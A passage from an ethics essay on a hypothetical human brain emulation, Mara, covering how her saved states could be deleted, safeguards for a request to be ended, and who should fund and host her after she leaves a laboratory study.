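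Deleting a file usually removes only the computer's record of where it is stored. Even overwriting is unreliable on solid-state drives, which move data around and may leave old copies in spare parts of the chip. The American National Institute of Standards and Technology's guidelines on erasing storage therefore allow destroying an encryption key as one method, under certain conditions. If Mara's saved states have always been encrypted, the laboratory can make them unreadable by destroying every copy of the keys, including her own key and the one her trustee shares with the laboratory. It can then shred the disks.

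No procedure can prove that nobody kept a copy, because Mara's mind has to be unencrypted while she runs and an engineer with access could have copied it months ago. An outside inspector can compare the laboratory's records with the equipment logs, but some doubt will remain. If five storage sites each had an independent 2% chance of holding a forgotten readable copy, the chance that at least one existed would be about 10%. Keeping fewer copies would reduce that risk but would make Mara less safe while she wanted to live, so the laboratory should tell her how many exist well before she decides anything.

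### If a saved state survives

Whether a surviving saved state defeats Mara's request depends on what she wanted. If she only wanted an unpleasant experience to stop, it has stopped, and she may not mind that the saved state still exists. If she wanted never to wake again, her request has not been met as long as someone might restart her. In the earlier model of an open-ended pause, she had about a 9% chance of waking even at the very low restart rate.

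If the laboratory finds a saved state from a year before Mara's death, a person started from it would lack Mara's last year, and perhaps the experiences that made her want to die. Nobody should start that person, whether or not she would be Mara. Doing so would either bring Mara back against her wishes or make a new person out of Mara's private life without permission, and the laboratory would then have to host that new person.

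The laboratory has good reasons to ask Mara to accept a pause before deletion. She could be wrong about her future, and deletion removes any chance of correcting the mistake. Future engineers might also cure whatever made her life unbearable. But if she understands these reasons and refuses, they don't justify keeping a saved state against her will, even one that is sealed and never run. Similarly, a hospital may not freeze a patient's body against his will in case later doctors can revive him. A sealed file can also be stolen, and its next owner may run it.

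Bradley and Saad show that backups are a weaker safeguard than they might seem, even when an emulation wants to live. They consider whether Emma's company could avoid wrongfully destroying her by saving her at key moments, and reply that this would at best reduce wrongful destruction by multiplying wrongful creation. They also ask when the company should make the backups, and what would prevent somebody from wrongfully destroying them eventually. A laboratory that switches Mara off against her wishes should keep her saved state, because restarting her is the best remedy available, but keeping it would not make the shutdown acceptable.

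The one good reason to delay deletion is that, if the laboratory has mistreated Mara, her mind may contain the best evidence, and a guilty laboratory would willingly help her erase it. She should be able to testify to someone outside the laboratory before she stops running, and investigators should secure the laboratory's logs. If a court still needs her saved state, it could order a custodian to keep it for a fixed period without running it. The custodian should then delete it.

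### Safeguards for the request

Before anyone carries out the request, they need good evidence that it is Mara's own. Bradley and Saad note that we demand stronger evidence of informed consent from someone giving a kidney to a stranger than from a patient having routine treatment for her own benefit. Ending Mara would save the laboratory a lot of money, which is a reason to demand even stronger evidence.

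Engineers could also have shaped Mara's wish to be ended. Bradley and Saad discuss Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft invented by Schwitzgebel and Garza, whose makers design it to dive joyfully into the sun. It believes it has freely chosen the mission, but its sincerity is very weak evidence that its makers have treated it well. An independent engineer should therefore check whether anyone has altered Mara's moods or motives. If someone has, Mara should have the chance to consider her request with the change reversed.

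She may also want to die because of a fixable problem, such as a faulty hormone model, a slow machine or having nobody to talk to. Someone should offer to fix it and, as with a pause, she should have a real chance to keep running elsewhere before anyone acts on her choice.

Laws on assisted dying often require people to repeat their request or wait. Oregon normally requires two spoken requests at least 15 days apart and a written one. Canada requires an assessment period of at least 90 days when a person's natural death is not reasonably foreseeable, a case closer to Mara's.

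Mara should usually be running during a waiting period. If the laboratory pauses her for 90 days, she will wake with the thought she had when she stopped, as if no time had passed. The pause would give others time to repair a fault or find her a host, but it would not test whether her wish lasts. For the same reason, the law should count days as she experiences them. At a tenth of normal speed, a 15-day wait would give her only a day and a half to reconsider.

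Running for 90 days could be cruel if she is in pain that nobody can relieve. In that case she should be able to spend most of the wait paused and wake briefly, perhaps once a month, to hear about any progress and say whether she has changed her mind. This tests her wish less thoroughly but avoids making her suffer to prove she means it.

Mara may not want to depend on anyone's agreement. In Greg Egan's 1994 novel *Permutation City*, software people called Copies can "bale out" by ending themselves. One Copy tries to do so and discovers that the man it was copied from has disabled the option. Mara's host could also disable a stop control, so someone outside the laboratory should install and maintain it. Like Barney Clark's key, such a control can't replace the other ways of leaving.

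Someone who controlled Mara's machines could make her suffer for a very long time and prevent her from dying. A stop control that always worked would limit that suffering, an advantage it would lack for most people. But it would also make it easy for her to act on passing despair, and a dishonest host could use it and claim that Mara pressed it.

These dangers are smaller if pressing the control doesn't immediately destroy Mara. The first press could pause her at once, with no questions, and send a sealed record to her trustee. After a day or two, the trustee would arrange for her to run in private, away from the laboratory, and ask what had happened and what she wanted. If she had already repeated her request and completed the waiting period, she could choose beforehand to make the first press final. Her trustee would then begin destroying the keys without waking her to ask again.

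## Who pays for and hosts an emulation that leaves

If Mara leaves the study, she could be ended, paused or kept running. Only ending her would cost almost nothing afterwards. If she is paused, somebody has to look after the disks, and if she keeps running, somebody has to pay for processors, electricity and engineers for as long as she runs. The laboratory is the obvious candidate to pay because it made her. But many philosophers deny that anyone must keep another person alive indefinitely, and some think that having created the person makes less difference than it seems to.

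### Whether the laboratory must go on supporting her

The best-known argument against such a duty comes from Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1971 article *A Defense of Abortion*. A woman wakes up connected to a famous violinist whose kidneys have failed, and who will die unless he can use hers for nine months. A society of music lovers kidnapped her because nobody else has the right blood type. Thomson thought it would be very kind of the woman to stay, but that she was allowed to unplug herself, because a right to life does not include a right to use somebody else's body. If the violinist needed her for nine years, or for good, it would be even harder to insist that she stay. Mara's laboratory can likewise argue that her right to life gives her no claim on its machines, least of all for centuries.

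The comparison favors the laboratory too much. Nobody forced the laboratory to support Mara, and she needs its computers, which are much easier to give up than a kidney. Thomson also judged people who take on a dependant differently. She wrote that parents who take a baby home when they could have put it up for adoption have assumed responsibility for it. They can't later withdraw their support and let it die because they find it hard to keep providing for it. The laboratory started Mara on purpose and ran her for two years, which seems very similar to taking a baby home.

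The laboratory could draw a better argument from Harry Silverstein and David Boonin, two other philosophers who wrote about abortion. They distinguished causing someone to exist from causing that person to need help. In their example, a doctor saves a dying violinist with the only drug available, knowing that it may ruin his kidneys years later. When they fail, only the doctor's kidneys can keep him alive. He is alive to need them only because she saved him, but she had no way to save him without risking his kidneys, so Boonin concluded that she has no special duty to lend him hers. Similarly, the laboratory caused Mara to exist, but nobody could have made an emulation who did not need a computer.

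How well this argument applies to Mara depends partly on whether she is the same person as her donor. If she is, and the donor was healthy, the laboratory certainly caused her need, because she could think without a computer before and now she can't. If the donor was dying, the laboratory is much more like the doctor. If Mara is a new person, she has never existed without the need, and the argument applies to her as it does to a fetus.

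Even then, it does not fully excuse the laboratory. Every emulation needs some computer, but Mara did not have to depend on this laboratory's computers or be left with no money of her own. The laboratory could have written her software to run elsewhere, found a second host before starting her, or set up a fund for her. If the doctor had had another drug that would have saved the violinist without harming his kidneys, and had not used it because it cost more, most of us would think she owed him a great deal.

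The laboratory may reply that it could not afford the better drug, and that Mara has nothing to complain about because it would never have made her if it had also needed to pay for a fund. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2015) discusses this reply and imagines an owner who builds a robot with a human-like mind for $1,000 and pays $10 a month to maintain it. After a couple of years he would rather spend the $10 on a magazine subscription, and when the robot protests, he calls it an ingrate. Schwitzgebel and Garza compare him to Ana and Vijay, who kill their son painlessly on his ninth birthday so that they can buy a boat. Ana and Vijay would not have had a child if they had known they would be paying until he was eighteen, and he had eight happy years, but neither fact excuses them. The boy may owe his parents his existence, but Schwitzgebel and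 Garza say this is "not a callable debt".

Their reply seems right, and it meets the same objection as the baseline of never having existed, but it does not settle how long the duty lasts. Parents can usually stop paying once their child can earn a living, and can pass the duty on earlier through adoption. Schwitzgebel and Garza admit that an AI capable of mature judgement from the start is not quite like a child. They describe the creator's burden as supporting the new being, or at least sending it out with a fair chance of a satisfactory life. For Mara, a fair chance would mean another host and the means to pay for it. The laboratory need not support her for as long as she exists, but its duty can't end on a fixed date if she still has nowhere to go.

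The argument from moral entanglement, which Zhao and Lin applied to implants, does not depend on who created Mara. According to The Hastings Center's *Neuroscience and Society Series*, Sara Goering, Andrew Brown and Eran Klein call people in neural-device trials "brain pioneers", who entrust researchers with access to their brains. Goering and her colleagues argue that researchers and funders owe these volunteers more than the usual benefits of taking part, often including continued use of the device. Mara's researchers have had more access to her mind than any surgeon has had to a patient's. By this argument, they would still owe her something if another institution had created her and lent her to them, though they would not be like her parents.

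Moral entanglement explains why researchers owe something better than it explains how much they owe. It also spreads the obligation across many parties. *Ethical implications of neurotechnology in industry-academia partnerships* reports interviews in which patients and research participants expected academics, companies and doctors to coordinate long-term care. But when so many people share responsibility, each can assume that someone else is dealing with it. One party should therefore answer to Mara for the whole bill, even if it recovers some of the money from others. The laboratory is the natural choice because it decided to start her and could have checked first that funding was available. Bostrom and Shulman hold that both the original developer of a digital mind and whoever causes a particular copy to exist must consider that copy's welfare. If another laboratory had started Ines, that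 laboratory would be answerable for her.

### What hosting might cost

A rough yearly cost for running an emulation is

computing needed at normal speed × fraction of normal speed × yearly price of computing.

The first of these is the least certain. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gave estimates for different levels of detail. Simulating a human brain as a network of simple spiking neurons would take about 10^18 operations a second. Modelling the electrical behaviour of each neuron's parts would raise this to about 10^22, and including the cells' metabolism would raise it to about 10^25. Most participants in the workshop behind the roadmap expected the necessary level of detail to fall within this range. Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy gave a much lower figure of around 10^15, but that was for a machine that could do the brain's tasks, which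 is easier than reproducing a particular person.

Renting a graphics processor capable of 10^15 operations a second would cost about $17,500 a year at $2 an hour, roughly the going rate in 2026.

| Level of detail | Operations a second | Yearly cost at normal speed | Yearly cost at one-tenth speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple spiking neurons | 10^18 | $17.5 million | $1.75 million |
| Electrical behaviour within neurons | 10^22 | $175 billion | $17.5 billion |
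| Metabolism as well | 10^25 | $175 trillion | $17.5 trillion |

The estimates differ by a factor of ten million, and the highest is more than the world produces in a year. Even the lowest may be too low, because it counts only arithmetic. If Mara's state filled two petabytes and each processor held 288 gigabytes, she would need about 7,000 processors to store it, compared with 1,000 for the arithmetic. Running her slowly would not shrink her state, so the savings in the last column depend on engineers finding a way to keep much of it in slower, cheaper memory.

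Storing her record costs far less than running her. The cheapest cloud archives charge around $1 per terabyte per month, so one copy of a two-petabyte record would cost about $24,000 a year, and three copies in different places about $72,000. That is less than half a per cent of the lowest cost of running her at normal speed.

The economist Robin Hanson saw running an emulation slowly as a form of retirement. His 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes an economy of emulations in which running costs are roughly proportional to speed. Emulations who no longer have work can slow down and live on modest savings for a very long time. Hanson expected this economy to double about every month, so even a small investment would soon pay for a slow retirement. He also thought slow retirees would have low status and would be in danger if society became unstable, since much could change outside in what felt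 to them like a short time.

A year at one-tenth speed costs less mainly because Mara would experience only about five weeks of it. She could still gain if computing kept getting cheaper, since more of her life would take place after prices had fallen. But fifty years of experience would take five hundred calendar years, and very few companies or charities have lasted that long. Bostrom and Shulman worry that if history speeds up in a digital world, living a normal lifespan would mean surviving an implausible number of wars, revolutions and expropriations. A slow emulation would face this problem even if history continued at its present pace.

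### How large a fund she would need

Computing will probably cost much less by the time anyone can make a human emulation. If prices fell by 20% a year, the lowest estimate for running one at normal speed would drop to about $100,000 a year in 23 years. Suppose that this is what Mara costs when she first runs, and that the laboratory wants a fund that will pay for her indefinitely. The amount it needs is

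F = C / (i + g),

where C is the cost in the first year, i is the fund's yearly return after inflation, and g is the fraction by which computing prices fall each year.

With a return of 2% and no fall in prices, F is $5 million, and the fund pays the bill entirely from its returns. If prices fall by 20% a year, F is only about $455,000. In the first year, this fund earns about $9,000 and pays out $100,000, leaving about $364,000, or 80% of what it started with. The next year's bill is also 80% of the first, or $80,000. The fund and the bill keep shrinking at the same rate, so the money never runs out.

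The $455,000 estimate is lower than the $5 million one because it assumes that computer chips will keep getting cheaper. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, a research institute, found in 2022 that the performance of graphics processors per dollar had doubled about every two and a half years since 2006, which amounts to a price fall of about 24% a year. That trend may not last. If prices fell by 20% a year for ten years and then stopped falling, the fund would need about $855,000, nearly twice the lower estimate.

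The formula also assumes that all of Mara's costs fall as fast as the price of chips, but she needs engineers, insurance and sometimes a lawyer. Suppose that these account for $20,000 of her first $100,000 and never get cheaper.

| Yearly fall in computing prices | Fund if the whole cost falls | Fund if $20,000 of it never falls |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $5 million | $5 million |
| 5% | $1.43 million | $2.14 million |
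| 10% | $833,000 | $1.67 million |
| 20% | $455,000 | $1.36 million |

In the last row, $1 million of the $1.36 million covers costs that don't change with Mara's speed. Slowing her to one-tenth speed would therefore save much less than Hanson's scenario suggests. Even if her computing bill fell by nine-tenths, the fund would need about $1.04 million. Sharing staff would help more, because no engineer would look after a single emulation for $20,000 a year, but a small team could look after fifty at that rate.

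### Who should contribute

Mara would have needed hosting just as much if she had completed all five years, so her withdrawal does not create the cost. A laboratory that hosted only the emulations who finished would make hosting a reward for staying. Van Stuijvenberg, Bassil and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Guidance for Investigational Implantable Neural Device Studies*, recommend that post-trial arrangements cover all participants, however the trial turns out for them. The money for hosting an emulation should be in place before she first runs, and her access to it should not depend on how or when she leaves.

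The sponsor should pay first, since it wanted the research and can estimate the cost in advance. Sponsors of implant trials often haven't. The Dana Foundation's *Neuroscience and Society, a Featured Article Series by the Hastings Center* (2024) reported that nothing required those running US brain-implant trials to commit to care afterwards. Insurers do not pay for investigational implants. A systematic review, *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, mentions participants who had to give up their devices because the trial was short of money, and who would have taken out second mortgages to keep them. Mara could not get a mortgage to pay for her hosting.

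European guidance is stricter but still leaves gaps. According to van Stuijvenberg and colleagues, the law requires researchers to respect withdrawal, and ethical guidelines require them to settle the costs of maintenance and removal before the study starts. Only proposals in the academic literature recommend continued access for everyone who benefits from a device. A laboratory could therefore meet every legal requirement in this guidance without promising to keep Mara running.

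The donor's estate could also pay. Many people who plan to be frozen already fund it through life insurance, and a donor who hoped to survive as an emulation might be willing to do the same. Chomanski suggests that if emulation preserves identity, people could arrange protection for their emulated lives before the procedure. The estate can reasonably pay for extras, such as a better body or a faster machine. It should not be the only source of money, because then the laboratory could study Mara without paying for what it had created, and only rich people could become donors.

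Governments have taken on comparable bills before. In 1972 the United States Congress extended Medicare to most Americans with kidney failure, whatever their age, and the programme has paid for dialysis ever since, at a much higher cost than Congress expected. An emulation kept alive by machines seems to have a similar claim to public support. But no company can profit by creating more people with kidney failure, whereas if taxpayers hosted every abandoned emulation, a laboratory could start 22 copies to find one who would agree to its tests and leave the public to support the other 21. Bostrom and Shulman note that a universal safety net for digital minds would require limits on their reproduction in the short run. A state that promises to host emulations therefore has to control who may start them and charge those who do.

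Insurance is better suited to the risk that a sponsor fails. Suppose that each laboratory has a 1% chance of collapsing in a given year and leaving behind one emulation who needs a fund of $1.36 million. Each laboratory would pay about $13,600 a year into a common pool, plus administrative costs. But a jump in chip prices or a loss of interest among investors could bankrupt many laboratories at once, when hosting was hardest to find. A government would need to back the pool in those years, as governments do with bank deposits.

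Mara's own earnings would give her more independence than any of these sources. Chomanski assumes that emulations could do valuable work and would spend part of their income on protection. Some probably could do such work, but Hanson expected competition among copies to push wages down to little more than the cost of running an emulation. Other laboratories would also pay well to study Mara as the first human emulation, but if she needed that money to stay alive, she would have no choice about joining another study after leaving the first. She should be guaranteed basic hosting whether or not she works, and be free to work for extras such as a faster machine or a nicer house.

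### Protecting the money if the laboratory fails

A fund is no use to Mara if it disappears with the laboratory. Users of the Argus II, a retinal implant that gave blind people a crude form of vision, lost support when its maker, Second Sight, came close to collapse in 2020 and laid off most of its staff. More than 350 people had received the implant, which the company stopped producing in 2019. In a 2022 investigation for *IEEE Spectrum*, Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris described users who could no longer get repairs or answers. One had broken his external processor and had to look elsewhere for a replacement. The implants stayed in people's eyes, and some still worked, but their users knew that another fault might permanently disable them.

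Second Sight raised more money and in 2022 merged with a company that was developing drug implants, without going through a formal bankruptcy. A contract that promised users help only when a court declared the maker insolvent would have given them nothing. Mara can't wait for a court to decide whether the laboratory is solvent, so her fund should start paying when her hosting is at risk, for example if the laboratory misses a payment to its electricity supplier or dismisses the last engineer who can repair her.

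After the bodies thawed at Chatsworth, some relatives sued Robert Nelson and won damages, but the money could not reverse the thaw. Compensation would not help Mara either if it arrived after her record was gone. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues note that European law requires insurance, a guarantee or something similar to compensate people harmed by a device study, and they recommend that this coverage explicitly include the maker's bankruptcy. When the study involves an emulation, the insurer should have to provide or pay for hosting while the emulation still exists.

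A promise in the consent form gives Mara little protection. If the laboratory went bankrupt, she would at best be one of many creditors, and the liquidator would be trying to sell the machines she was running on. A trust is much safer. The laboratory hands the money to trustees, who must spend it on her, and the laboratory's creditors generally can't take it. A trust's beneficiary would normally have to be a person, but American states allow trusts for the care of pets, so a legislature could allow one for an emulation before deciding whether she was a person. It would also have to let the trust last indefinitely, as some states already do for ordinary trusts.

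A bond costs less at the beginning, because the laboratory only pays another company to guarantee its obligations. Mining companies often post bonds to ensure that someone will restore the land. But bonds usually have to be renewed, and a guarantor may refuse when it expects trouble. Regulators have also sometimes accepted weak guarantees. Several large American coal companies that went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 had backed much of their cleanup with little more than their own finances. A bond could reasonably cover Mara's first months while the laboratory pays into a trust, but not the rest of her life.

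The closest existing model is the money that nuclear power companies set aside to dismantle their reactors. American operators commonly pay into outside trusts while a plant is earning money. They must report regularly on whether they have enough, and the regulator can require more. Mara's trustees should recalculate her fund every year or two, because a small change in chip prices greatly changes how much it needs. Regular reviews can't guarantee that there will be enough money. Between 2020 and 2022, the British government had to add more than £10 billion to the fund for dismantling one group of reactors. Those reactors had earned money for decades, but a memory study may never earn any, so the laboratory should fill Mara's trust before it starts her.

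Cryonics organizations learned a similar lesson after Chatsworth. Alcor, in Arizona, puts part of each patient's fee into a separate trust and tries to pay for storage from the returns. This arrangement has kept bodies frozen for decades. But liquid nitrogen is cheap and frozen patients make no requests, so the arrangement has not been tested with anything as demanding as a running emulation.

Trustees also can't pay for repairs that nobody knows how to make. The *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* describe efforts to deal with "abandonware", devices that no longer have support, and a plan for open-source hardware and software that universities, clinicians and small companies could maintain together. If several groups were using and repairing the program that runs Mara, her trustees would have someone to hire when the laboratory closed. Otherwise, even a fully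 funded trust might only be able to pay for storage.

### One public host or several competing ones

The simplest arrangement would be a public institution that takes in every emulation who leaves a study. It could share engineers and spare machines among all its residents, and a government is less likely than a start-up to collapse suddenly. But its residents would have nowhere else to go if it treated them badly or lost its budget.

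Chomanski would object to putting one institution in charge, because he thinks an emulation is less vulnerable when more independent parties can give her what she needs. He also warns that special interests might capture a body that licensed the making of emulations, a fear that critics of licensing parents have about that proposal. Some political philosophers answer that democratic citizens can challenge officials who abuse their power, but Chomanski doubts that most voters would know or care enough about emulations to do so.

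Under the competition that Chomanski prefers, a protection agency would have a reason to look for badly treated emulations because each would be a potential customer. It might even find secret laboratories by monitoring energy use. Alternatively, emulations could choose their citizenship, and governments would compete to attract them as taxpayers. Chomanski says these proposals are only outlines.

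But such competition helps people with money. After two years of memory tests, Mara may leave the study without a bank account. A seriously damaged emulation would be an even less attractive customer. Chomanski accepts that his scheme would not work for emulated animals, which can't sign contracts, and proposes letting other people sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. Damaged human emulations would need something similar, but a lawsuit can't make a host willing to take them.

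Competing hosts might also be less independent than they look. Hosts that rent processors from the same cloud company could all fail at once. As long as only a few human emulations exist, there may not be enough business to support even two hosts.

Most of the benefits Chomanski describes would remain if the emulation, not the host, owned the money. Mara's trust could pay any approved host she chose, and transfer its payments to a new host if she moved. A public host would take any emulation the others refused, and would take Mara if her own host closed. It would have to keep some machines free for this, which would look wasteful in most years. Hosts should also not be allowed to make up for low fees by doing research on their residents, or Mara would soon be a research subject again.

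### Whether the cost would stop the research

Laboratories could object that nobody will make emulations if doing so means paying to run each one forever. The objection has some force, because few grants would cover the fund required. At the lowest 2026 estimate of $17.5 million a year, the formula gives a fund of about $80 million even if the whole cost falls by 20% a year, and $875 million if it never falls. A strict rule might end some valuable projects or drive them to countries without one. Chomanski warns that banning emulations altogether could encourage black markets, and a very expensive duty might have some of the same effect.

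But the duty adds less to the cost than the objection suggests. If Mara costs $100,000 to run in her first year and the whole cost falls by 20% a year, a fund of $455,000 would pay for all five years of the study and leave about $149,000, enough to run her indefinitely at the lower prices of that time. Most of the fund is money the laboratory would have spent on the study anyway. If $20,000 of the yearly cost never fell, the fund would need to have about $1.12 million left after five years. That is a serious expense for a memory study, but it would pay for the rest of a person's life.

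HIV research suggests that a duty to support participants after a trial need not stop research. In some early trials in developing countries, participants' health improved, then declined when the trial ended and the drugs stopped. Hansson reports that people now generally agree that this is unacceptable and that funders and organisers must ensure adequate treatment afterwards. HIV trials continued even though treatment is lifelong. They had an advantage over emulation research, because drug prices fell and governments and charities paid to treat millions of people outside the trials.

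Hansson's rule for implants, that a team should not run a trial if it can't afford to let people leave, is still right for emulations. Without it, a laboratory could leave the cost of withdrawal unfunded, and Mara, who had no part in planning the study, would cease to exist if she left. If a laboratory in good faith sets aside enough money on reasonable forecasts and the fund still runs short fifty years later, it has met its obligation to her, and the public should make up the difference. A laboratory that began with no fund, in the hope that chips would get cheaper or that Mara would agree to a pause, would not have met that obligation.

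Laboratories that can't raise the money can study smaller pieces of brain, or wait. If computing prices fall by 20% a year, a ten-year delay would cut the computing bill by almost 90%. Some people would lose by waiting, including patients the research might have helped and donors who die before it starts. That gives them good reason to ask the public to pay for emulation research sooner, but it doesn't justify asking that Mara go without a fund.
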